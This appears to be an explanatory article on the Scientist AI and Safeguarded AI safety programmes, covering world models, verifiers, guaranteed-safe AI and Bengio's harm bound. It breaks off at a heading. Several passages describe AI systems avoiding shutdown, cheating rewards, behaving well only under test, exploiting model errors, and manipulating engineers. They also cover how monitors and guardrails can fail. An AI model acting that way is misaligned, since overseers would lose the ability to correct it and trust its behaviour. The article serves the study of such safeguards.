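# Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI: how two AI safety programmes worked together and drew apart, 2024 to 2026

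## The two research programmes before May 2024

Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI are research programmes that both aim to quantify the risk that an AI system will cause serious harm, and to restrain the system when that risk is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, proposed Scientist AI, an AI that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its first director was David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad". Both men set out their plans in detail in February 2024. Three months later they co-wrote, with others, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which places both plans in one family of approaches.

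An electricity grid can illustrate both programmes. An AI system might propose new settings every few minutes, such as how much each power station should generate and which batteries should charge. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even small improvements are worth a lot. But a bad proposal could overload a transmission line and cut the power to a city, so the operator would want to know how likely that is before applying the settings.

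### ARIA and the Safeguarded AI thesis

The March 2020 Budget confirmed £800 million for a new research funder. In its policy paper, the UK government modelled the funder on DARPA, the US defence research agency whose early work on computer networks led to the internet. The funder, ARIA, formally came into being in January 2023, according to the UK government's *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established* (2023). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows it to favour research that carries a high risk of failure. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, ARIA's programme directors get large budgets and considerable freedom. One director's technical convictions can therefore shape a whole programme.

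ARIA spread the £59 million over four years and began with a £3.5 million call for work on the underlying mathematics. It promised applicants a decision on 10 July 2024 (*Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*), so in May the programme had a budget but was still being planned.

The plan itself is the programme thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*. It begins with the weakness of testing. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst answers they can. A bad answer proves that there is a problem. A clean result says little about prompts that nobody tried. In the grid example, a controller might do well on every day in the archive and still fail in a storm unlike any of them. Dalrymple wants a statement that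 covers a whole, possibly infinite, family of conditions:

For every condition C in the family, P(the system behaves unsafely under C) ≤ p.

Nobody can establish such a statement by sampling alone. It requires a proof, and a proof requires three things.

The first is a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. For the grid, it would contain the power-flow equations, the line capacities, and the possible ranges of demand, weather and equipment failure. According to the thesis, this requires a modelling language that can represent both ordinary probabilities and unknowns to which nobody can assign a probability.

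The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It has to refer to events in the world, such as a blackout, not just the AI's inputs and outputs, so the world model must come first. Dalrymple's sample specification requires the AI controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. A blackout that would have happened anyway does not count against the controller.

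The last component is the **verifier**, which checks, with evidence others can audit, that a system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the thesis, the verifier is a proof checker and the evidence is a "proof certificate", which gives enough detail for a very simple program to confirm that an argument is correct.

In the first stage, grid engineers work with AI assistants that read scientific papers and measurements and suggest additions to the world model. People review every suggestion before it enters a shared, version-controlled library. Groups of stakeholders deliberate about which risks are acceptable, and their decisions go into the specification. Dalrymple would limit the AI at this stage to roughly human level. The second stage may use far more capable AI, inside a secure environment, to train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the controller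 satisfies the specification. If the checker accepts the proof, the operator can deploy the controller. If the checker finds a case where the controller violates the specification, that case can go back into the training data.

ARIA calls the AI capabilities that do this work a "gatekeeper". The arrangement is attractive because the most powerful component needs the least trust. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and people can verify the checker itself by formal methods. An opaque AI, even one that people have reason to distrust, can search for the proof, because a sound checker will reject an invalid proof from any source.

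However, the proof is reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate. If hot weather reduces a transmission line's capacity and the model leaves this out, a controller with a valid certificate could still overload the line. For this reason, Dalrymple bases trust on human audit, and adds monitoring that compares incoming data with the model while the system runs. In one design he cites, a fast verifier must also confirm before each action that a simple backup controller could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. This helps when the system departs from the model slowly enough for the change to be noticed, but it helps less when an omission shows up only when the line trips, because the fast verifier relies on the same model.

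The thesis divides the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a common objection. The tooling area (at first called "Scaffolding") would build the language, the library and the checker, to answer the objection that nobody can specify real-world safety formally. The machine-learning area would address the objection that verified systems could not compete with ordinary ones, and the applications area the objection that nobody would use them. Candidates for an early demonstration had to be "known in principle", meaning that they were difficult because they had many moving parts, not because the science was missing. Electricity grids fit that description well, and ARIA's 2026 replacement for the thesis still lists grid balancing among the uses. A success there would show that the method works where engineers already understand the physics, but not whether anyone can write an adequate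 model for an AI system that advises a government or carries out biological research.

Dalrymple argues that if such assemblages could reduce the danger from hostile AI to an acceptable level within 15 years, and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn, rival developers might find it in their own interest to agree to use superhuman AI only in this form. He presents this as the result of a simplified game-theoretic model.

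### Bengio's AI scientists

Bengio came to the problem from machine learning. In early 2023, Bengio and Hu argued in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that large language models mix knowledge of how the world works with the skill of drawing answers from it, and that the two should be separate. Their example is the board game Go. The world model is the game's few rules, but playing at champion level takes a very large neural network, which they call an inference machine.

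Exact inference is usually infeasible because the number of combinations to consider grows too quickly. Their remedy is **amortised inference**, which means training a neural network to approximate answers to probability questions that would take too much computation to answer exactly each time. Bengio and Hu compare it to schooling. After two decades of practice, a scientist can answer hard questions quickly, while someone without schooling would have to work out each answer from scratch. A grid operator who needs a risk estimate every few minutes similarly needs the heavy computation done in advance.

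In May 2023 Bengio's *AI Scientists* proposed a use for such networks in AI safety, based on the difference between an agent and a predictor. An **agent** chooses actions to reach a goal, for example by setting the grid to minimise cost. A **predictor** estimates what is true or what will happen, for example by reporting a 2% chance of overload, and leaves others to act. Bengio worried that agents would form subgoals their designers did not foresee, such as avoiding being switched off. His AI scientist would be modelled on a theoretical physicist who never runs an experiment. It would read the data and propose theories without having goals of its own.

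A predictor trained without goals can still be used as an agent. In a later revision of the post, Bengio separates a network that only generates theories from a second network that answers questions. He calls the second one an "AI Agent" because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal, feed it sensor readings and carry out its answers. The grid predictor would become a grid controller if an engineer asked it which settings minimise cost and wired its answers to the power stations.

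Bengio did not think a pure scientist AI would be enough. In his December 2023 talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023), he said that defending against hostile AI systems would probably require an AI that can act in real time. He therefore needed a way to make an acting system safe, and he looked for it in how such a system handles uncertainty.

In the talk, Bengio gives the example of a robot facing two doors, with two theories that fit everything it has seen. Under the first, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing if it goes right. A robot that has settled on the second theory goes left and may kill someone, while one that considers both goes right. Bengio argues that standard training tends to settle on one of the many theories that fit the data, and so produces systems that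 are sometimes confidently wrong.

Keeping both theories in mind has an exact meaning in probability theory. The **posterior** is the set of probabilities assigned to rival hypotheses after the data have been taken into account. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the post of February 2024, treats each hypothesis H as a computer program that could have generated the data D. Before any data arrive, a program of length L gets a weight proportional to 2 to the power of −L, so that simpler explanations start ahead. Bayes' rule then gives

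P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H),

or in words, a hypothesis is credible to the extent that it is simple and makes the data likely.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the grid on a hot evening, with invented numbers. The first has a posterior probability of 98% and implies a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout if the operator applies the proposed settings. The second has a posterior probability of 2% and implies a 50% chance of a blackout, because heat has reduced the capacity of a line. A system that uses only the first hypothesis reports a risk of one in a million. Averaging over both, weighted by their probabilities, gives a risk of about 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. If the limit on blackout risk is 1 in 10,000, the operator should refuse the settings.

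Bengio first states informally that an AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. Because the correct hypothesis is assumed to be among the plausible ones, this rule blocks every harmful action. In his formal version, the AI rejects an action if the joint probability of any one hypothesis and harm, given the action and its context, exceeds a threshold. This test is somewhat weaker. If a thousand hypotheses each contributed a risk of 1 in 20,000, none would cross a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the total risk would be 5%. The threshold therefore has to be well below the risk that people are willing to accept.

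"Convergent" in the title means that Bengio expects the safety guarantee to approach an exact upper bound on risk as more computing power allows the network to grow and train for longer. In the December talk he contrasted this with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, where a more capable system may become better at cheating its reward. Convergence guarantees little about a particular network at a particular moment. A network may give weight to false hypotheses, which makes it too cautious, or get the probabilities slightly wrong, which further training can correct. The serious error, according to Bengio, is to miss a true hypothesis altogether. Drawing more samples from the network will not reveal this error, because the network almost never generates the missed hypothesis.

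Bengio offers two remedies. Training can deliberately explore hypotheses to which the current network assigns low probability. It can also draw on every theory that people have written down, so that the system misses only what humans miss too. The second remedy gives a more modest guarantee, which he described in the talk as being no worse than any human. An action might still be very dangerous, but no person with a sound theory would have foreseen a danger that the system failed to predict.

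There was little evidence that this could work at scale. Bengio's group had trained networks to sample from posteriors over causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which, but he called this work fairly small compared with a full world model. A researcher from MIT told him at the talk that some colleagues there did not expect amortised inference to succeed, because a network trained on one kind of observation may face another. Bengio replied that neural networks generalise well, and that a Bayesian system would report high uncertainty in situations it could not handle. That uncertainty is reliable only if the posterior is roughly right. A network that has missed the hypothesis about hot weather will report a low risk with no sign of uncertainty.

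### Where the plans met and where they parted

By February 2024 Bengio and Dalrymple were in contact. Bengio calls Dalrymple "my collaborator" and refers readers to the ARIA thesis for the kind of approach that interests them both. He writes that searching for a dangerous hypothesis and not finding one gives some confidence, but a proof that none exists would be better. To get such a proof, he would borrow the branch-and-bound certificate, which divides the possibilities into regions and proves a limit for each. Dalrymple lists the same kind of certificate among those his checker should accept. The thesis also names learning to approximate posteriors as a job for its modelling assistants, and it cites an article by Bengio on the risk of rogue AI.

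Both plans use AI to check AI, since people cannot examine every action of a fast system, and both define safety as keeping the probability of harm below a limit chosen by humans. Bengio's plan separates proposing actions from checking them less strictly. In his February post, the same network does both. He counts this as an advantage because any hypothesis missing from the checking is also missing from the planning.

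The two programmes differ over where the knowledge in a world model comes from. Dalrymple's world model is a document that people write with AI help, review line by line and own. Bengio's is a large collection of hypotheses learned by a network. Nobody will read most of them, although he hoped to train the network to favour ones that people can understand. The programmes also differ over how to define harm. In the ARIA thesis, stakeholders negotiate a definition and engineers formalise it, whereas Bengio would have the AI infer the plausible meanings from all of human culture, perhaps starting from a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

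Each approach has a drawback, as in the example of the hot transmission line. Under Dalrymple's plan, an engineer can open the world model and see that it omits temperature, but somebody has to think to look, and somebody has to write such a model for every domain in which the AI will operate. Bengio's network might learn the effect of heat from the data without anyone's help, and could in principle do the same in fields that have no formal model. If it failed to, an engineer could not find the omission by reading the network.

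## The guaranteed-safe AI paper of May 2024

At the UK's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Bengio, Dalrymple, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT realised how similar their plans for safe AI were. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation" in its acknowledgements. Co-author Ben Goldhaber gives the same account in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. He worked at FAR AI, an organisation that incubates new lines of AI safety research. After talking with Dalrymple, Goldhaber and Nora Ammann set out to turn the overlap into a paper, running a series of workshops along the way.

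According to these accounts, no single person started the project, though Dalrymple was involved in every stage. He was at Bletchley, he encouraged the coordinators, and he and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. Bengio was one of six "core authors", who ranked below the lead drafters.

| Role | Authors and institutions |
|---|---|
| Lead authors and drafters | David Dalrymple (ARIA), Joar Skalse (Oxford) |
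| Core authors | Yoshua Bengio (Mila and University of Montreal), Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia (UC Berkeley), Max Tegmark (MIT), Steve Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research), Christian Szegedy (x.AI) |
| Contributing authors | Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Joseph Halpern (Cornell), Clark Barrett (Stanford), Ding Zhao (Carnegie Mellon), Tan Zhi-Xuan and Joshua Tenenbaum (MIT), Jeannette Wing (Columbia), Nora Ammann (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), Ben Goldhaber (FAR AI) |

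Dalrymple was the only author to list ARIA as his affiliation, and Bengio was the only one from Mila. Bengio took up his role at ARIA later.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" lists seven publications as central examples of the approach, including Dalrymple's thesis and Bengio's post of February 2024. At least one of the paper's 17 authors wrote or co-wrote each of the seven. The paper therefore states common ground among people who already favoured this kind of approach, which is weaker evidence that the plans converge than a finding by outsiders would be. It traces the three-part design to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the authors shared a high-level architecture but disagreed on how to build it.

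### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* repeats Dalrymple's complaint about testing and adds a comparison with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper argues that developers of powerful AI should carry a similar burden of proof. Tests can help meet it, but an AI that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

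The world model, safety specification and verifier are the ones Dalrymple had described in February. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives them a mathematical form. A guaranteed-safe AI system is a combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ of four things:

- π is the AI's **policy**. Given everything the AI has observed and done so far, it returns a probability for each possible next action. In the grid example, this is the controller.
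- m is the world model. For each state of the world and each action, it returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next.
- ψ is the safety specification. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy and a world model, for example the probability of a blackout within a year.
- V is the verifier. It calculates or estimates that number, and it may return a range.

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies within limits that people have set in advance.

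The world model returns a set of distributions because some unknowns have no agreed probability, which economists call **Knightian uncertainty**. Suppose engineers know only that a new type of switch fails at a rate between two values. The model then includes a distribution for every rate in that range. If the resulting risk of a blackout is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 20,000 a year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the controller passes because even the highest risk is below the limit.

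The authors also require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should **over-approximate**, allowing for more outcomes than can really occur, so that any errors are on the side of caution.

A guarantee of this kind is a conditional statement. If the world behaves as the model describes, the risk is below the limit. The authors give a simple formula for how much of this carries over to reality. Suppose someone has proved that a controller meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then

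P(the controller meets the specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the proof supports 97% confidence for a day, 42% for a month and almost none for a year. To keep the chance of failure over a year below 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be about one in a billion. The required accuracy rises steeply with the length of time the guarantee has to last. A modelling error means that the proof no longer covers what happens, though the error may not cause a blackout.

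"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" therefore suggests that operators could deploy a controller for a limited period and verify it again before the next period. It also repeats Dalrymple's call for monitoring and a backup controller. The backup matters because switching off the main system can itself be dangerous, as with a self-driving car on a motorway.

### The graded lists

There are many ways to build each component, and the authors rank them by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of how likely they are to work. The three scales are independent, so a Level 3 world model has no particular connection to a Level 3 verifier.

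| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the data and the system | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
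| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
| 4 | Models formally proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some terms to physical states | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
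| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Eventual full coverage, starting where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
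| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the world-model scale, have no world model. Level 0 lacks one because the developers have never spelled out their assumptions, and Level 5 doesn't need one because its proof makes no assumptions about the environment. Such proofs exist for small, self-contained tasks, such as proving that a sorting program puts every list in order. A system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

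"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only Levels 8, 9 and 10 of its verifier scale as strong enough. Suppose a verifier has searched all night for conditions under which the grid controller causes a blackout and has found none. A Level 6 verifier would eventually find one if it existed, but the operator does not know whether that would take another hour or another century. A Level 8 verifier also reports how much of the space it has left unsearched. A Level 9 verifier gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a blackout under the world model. Level 10 adds less than it seems to, because people do not need to read the proof if they can trust the program that checks it, and the authors note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for such a program.

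Reaching Level 9 for real software takes a lot of specialist labour. The paper suggests that AI could do most of it, and outlines a method from Szegedy's earlier work. One model translates mathematical texts into a formal language while another tries to prove the translated statements. A translation becomes training data for the translator if the checker accepts a proof of it and it helps to prove other statements as its informal original did. Successful proofs are used to train the prover. Such an AI would work only with a theorem prover and a library of formal facts, so it would learn little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it. This was the paper's most concrete engineering plan, but it addresses the verifier, and most of the criticism concerned the other two components.

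### Where the two plans stand on the lists

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" plots both plans on diagrams of the three scales and calls both central examples of guaranteed-safe AI. In the text, it assigns a number only to Bengio's world model, which it puts at "Level 2 (or 4, if the model passes additional checks)". It describes Bengio's plan from his February post.

Nobody can find an omission by reading Bengio's network, but the definition of Level 2 also includes a test that partly makes up for this. For example, an engineer can take a published model of how heat affects a transmission line and check how much probability the network assigns to it. A very low probability would expose the omission. The test finds only omissions that someone thinks to look for, so it covers known science better than unknown dangers.

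The paper does not assign a level to Dalrymple's plan, but the plan's description in the ARIA thesis closely matches some of the definitions. Level 3 calls for causal models, possibly generated with machine learning, that are "fully audited by human domain experts", which is how the thesis would have engineers build the shared library of models. The plan's checkable proof that the risk stays below a limit corresponds to a Level 9 verifier. Bengio's February guarantee, which becomes exact only as computing power grows without limit, belongs at Level 6 or 7. These placements are inferences from the wording of the levels.

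The paper seems to apply two standards. In the abstract, the authors say the verifier provides "an auditable proof certificate", which fits Dalrymple's plan but excludes Bengio's. Their full definition also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee". When nobody can find a proof or define harm formally, the guarantee may be an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges with more computation. This wording fits Bengio's plan well, but a few pages later the authors say that strong guarantees require Level 8 or above.

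A learned probabilistic model with an asymptotic guarantee therefore counts as guaranteed-safe AI, but it falls short of the assurance the authors think necessary. They did not settle whether such a guarantee is a stopgap until someone finds a proof, or a permanent alternative for areas where proofs are impossible. The answer matters to a grid operator, who has to accept or reject the settings today. Bengio returned to the problem in August 2024 with a bound on the probability of harm.

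*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests ways to bring the approaches closer. Developers could train the network to prefer theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back, so that people can inspect them. They could also combine the network with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps a population of candidate theories and reweights them as new data arrive. The network would propose promising candidates, and those that survived would become its training data. The candidates could be short programs, which are easier to read than the weights of a neural network. With enough human auditing, a learned model might then move from Level 2 to Level 3. People could audit a few such programs, but the safety of Bengio's method depends on averaging over many theories, including unlikely ones, and nobody could audit them all.

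In an online discussion of the paper, a defender used chess to argue that a learned model could support a proof even if people could not read the model. Suppose a network has learned the rules of chess from examples. Statistical tests can put an upper bound on the share of positions in which it gets the rules wrong. A verifier can then try to prove that, under the learned rules, a chess-playing AI cannot lose within a certain number of moves. Human opponents looking for weaknesses might miss a strategy that beats the AI, but the proof would cover every strategy. The defender conceded that the chess AI might steer towards positions where the learned rules are wrong. A low average error rate gives little protection against this, because the AI's choices, not chance, determine which positions come up.

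"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" committed its authors to fairly modest positions. They agreed that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a very capable AI, and that the developers of such an AI should have to show that the risk is acceptably low. They described their approaches as a portfolio of complementary efforts, to be pursued alongside less demanding methods such as evaluations. They announced no joint project and did not divide the work among themselves.

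### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

The authors expected critics to say that the world is too complex to model, and offered three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI can only carry out complicated plans reliably if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so if such an AI exists, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

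The reply about planning is the least convincing. An AI needs to predict the results of only one plan to do harm, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The AI's knowledge also doesn't have to be in a form that people can audit. The point about assumptions is sound, but it does not favour guaranteed-safe AI over methods that need weaker assumptions.

In August, Dickson (2024) pressed the objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification deduces conclusions from a complete set of rules, but the rules a computer could use for physics, chemistry and biology are far from complete. Even with complete rules, a prover would need far better data about the starting conditions than anyone is likely to collect. Dickson was puzzled that leading researchers mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades.

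Dickson also wrote that advocates believed they could prove failure rates of effectively zero for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the paper, because a safety specification can itself allow some probability of harm. The paper's formal definition confirms this. But the reply doesn't address whether the model is accurate, and a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on that just as much as a calculated risk of zero does. On the data problem, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" had already conceded part of Dickson's case in a footnote, which says that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

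Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the paper, also focused his criticism on biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that one proposal would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that scientists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does, and that the model would also need quantum chemistry.

How far this criticism applies depends on what people want to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains two proposals about machines that make DNA. In one, which the paper lists among the easy early tasks, the machine provably refuses to make certain pathogens. Its designers would need little more than a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to check orders against it. In the other, an AI estimates whether *any* given sequence could contribute to a pathogen, a toxin or another harmful substance. That requires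 a model of how molecular structure causes disease, the kind of knowledge Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach.

Critics in online discussions also argued that, to let an AI write software safely, a world model would have to tell harmless code from code with a hidden vulnerability, which may take about as much intelligence as the AI has. A defender answered that the model only has to predict what the specification mentions, and only for the outputs that the AI can produce. A proof that a bridge will survive an earthquake does not need a model of the Earth's climate. A critic replied that predicting even a few important variables can require predicting almost everything that influences them. The defender is right about bridges, which engineers can isolate from most of the world, but the critic is right about an AI that gives business advice to thousands of people, because nobody can isolate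 it in that way.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies a conflict between accuracy and readability in modelling human behaviour. It proposes that the model list everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier check each possibility. This suits the electricity grid, where a verifier can cover all levels of demand between a minimum and a maximum, but it works badly when almost anything could happen. If the list includes every way a person might react to a sentence, some reactions will be harmful, and the verifier will have to block the sentence.

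A co-author later responded to the criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, naming Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques. One commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations were feasible, and thought that monitoring a running system was an excellent idea but pointless for anybody who believed in the guarantee. This second remark overlooks that the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, and monitoring checks whether it is.

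Later demonstrations have come mainly from the easy end of the range. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a short Python program, and a formal proof then established that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark called it a toy example and said that a broader set of tasks would follow. Addition does not depend on the environment, so the proof needs no model of it and does not answer Dickson's objection. Less than a year after the paper appeared, one of its defenders agreed online that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, and pointed to ARIA-funded projects as the coming tests. ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning area in 2025.

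Of the proposed applications, software security has the most support among the critics. Hatfield-Dodds said he was broadly in favour of using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thought giving up generally capable AI in exchange would be uncompetitive. Another commenter under the co-author's post doubted most of the programme but wanted to keep this part. The rules of software are written down in full, so verifying it avoids the gaps in scientific knowledge that Dickson described.

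### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier needs a specification of which outcomes to forbid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a formal rule would need an extremely detailed world model. A weaker rule would forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful. Applying that rule would require extracting beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult, and people would still disagree about borderline cases.

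Engineers often replace a vague concept with something they can measure, but a powerful AI may satisfy the measure and defeat its purpose. A grid operator might define harm as the number of customers without electricity. A controller could then protect a thousand homes by cutting off one hospital. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" warns of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, and concludes that a specification for a capable planner may have to be very accurate. Learning the specification from human choices does not solve the problem, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

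In an appendix they offer a starting point for defining harm, based on causal models. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the controller cuts power to a street for an hour when it could have rerouted the supply. It has harmed the residents if the default is uninterrupted power, but not if the default is the hour-long outage the area normally has in a storm. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of default. The authors admit that applying the definition to a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

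They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety requires someone to state what the AI should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They add that AI could help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict, and that some useful properties are simple to state, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI hardware that stops working outside a permitted area. These replies hold for narrow tasks. For broad ones, the first reply is weaker, because an approach that offers weaker guarantees can work with a rougher statement of what people want.

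One reader in the online discussions feared that a cautious specification, which required the AI to satisfy many possible definitions of harm at once, might lead it to do nothing or to lock the world into whichever path seemed least harmful. A defender agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the plan to fail, but thought the AI could still do some valuable jobs. For example, robots could install solar panels under rules against hurting animals or permanently damaging existing structures, and talk to people only from a fixed script.

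The script is there because influence on people's minds is a harder case. The reader asked what specification would let an AI change someone's ideas radically without driving them insane. The defender offered none, and replied that until researchers know how to give an AI human values in full, the most capable systems should affect people only by achieving agreed goals in the world. That excludes chatbots with such capabilities. The reader objected that a malicious AI might still manipulate engineers through the designs it produced. The defender expected a training method from Bengio's line of work to reduce this risk by penalising needless complexity in the designs, and hoped to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025.

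*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presented the approach as suitable for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter there raised the same question, asking how anyone would over-approximate human psychology or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. If the answer was to use such systems only for tasks that people can verify formally, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would leave.

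## Bengio's bound on the probability of harm, August 2024

A grid operator has to accept or reject a controller's proposed settings before anyone knows which hypothesis about the grid is true. The operator could calculate the risk of a blackout from the true hypothesis, but has only data and a set of hypotheses that fit the data more or less well. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked whether these are enough to put an upper limit on the true risk. They assumed access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that returns exact posterior probabilities on request, and worked out what a guardrail, a component that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, could do with it.

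Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with an imagined committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, several complacent members can outweigh the one who is right. Adopting the highest estimate guarantees a figure at least as high as the correct one, but it also lets a single member with an implausible theory block any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore also take into account how plausible each theory is, measured by its posterior probability.

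In the terms of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the hypotheses and their posteriors form the world model, and the bound serves as the verifier. The safety specification is a yes-or-no variable, harm. Each hypothesis gives a probability of harm for a given action in given circumstances. Developers do not have to write a definition of harm, but they need a source of data about it, which the authors leave to future work. Existing "shields" blocked risky actions in a similar way but relied on a known model of the environment.

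The new bound works without a known model, but the true hypothesis must be in the set of hypotheses and have a prior probability above zero. The set can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered one by one. Computer programs can be numbered this way, and Bengio's February post treated every hypothesis as a program.

### Independent data

The simpler theorem applies when every observation comes independently from one unchanging source, like rolls of a die. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis then approaches 1. This result goes back to work by the mathematician Joseph Doob in 1949. On average, each new observation improves the odds of the true hypothesis against any rival, and the improvement is larger when the two hypotheses' predictions differ more.

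This can be fast or extremely slow. Suppose that a line trips on 20% of evenings, and that a rival hypothesis, under which it trips on 10%, starts out 1,000 times as credible as the true one. On average, it takes about 160 evenings of data to make the two equally credible. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000 and the rival's is 1 in 100,000, it takes about 49,000 evenings, or 135 years. Rare disasters are therefore the hardest risks to estimate from experience.

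Write τ for a hypothesis, τ* for the true one, D for the data, and x for the proposed action and its circumstances. For each x, the guardrail finds the hypothesis τ̃ with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D).

A hypothesis scores highly if it is both plausible and alarming. Once there are enough data, Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D).

The true risk is no higher than the risk that τ̃ predicts. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. Any other hypothesis that matches or beats it on the product of posterior and predicted risk must therefore predict at least as high a risk.

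In this example with invented numbers, the operator will accept a risk of up to 0.1, which is far too high for a real grid but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of a blackout | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is sound | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| The line is worn | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Heat has cut the line's capacity | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average of the three hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, is the sum of the last column, about 0.057, and an operator who used it would apply the settings. Under the new rule, the operator uses the prediction of the hypothesis with the largest product. That is the heat hypothesis, which predicts 0.5, so the operator refuses the settings.

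The rule in Bengio's February post compared the product with the threshold. The largest product here is 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 that rule would also have allowed the settings. In the August version, the product only selects the hypothesis, and the guardrail then evaluates the action using that hypothesis's prediction.

The theorem guarantees that the data will eventually be sufficient, but it provides no way to determine when they are. Suppose that the heat hypothesis is true but a run of unusual evenings has skewed the posteriors to 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. The worn-line hypothesis now has the largest product, 0.006 against 0.005. The guardrail therefore reports a risk of 0.02 when the true risk is 0.5, and the operator can't detect the error from the calculation.

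### Dependent data

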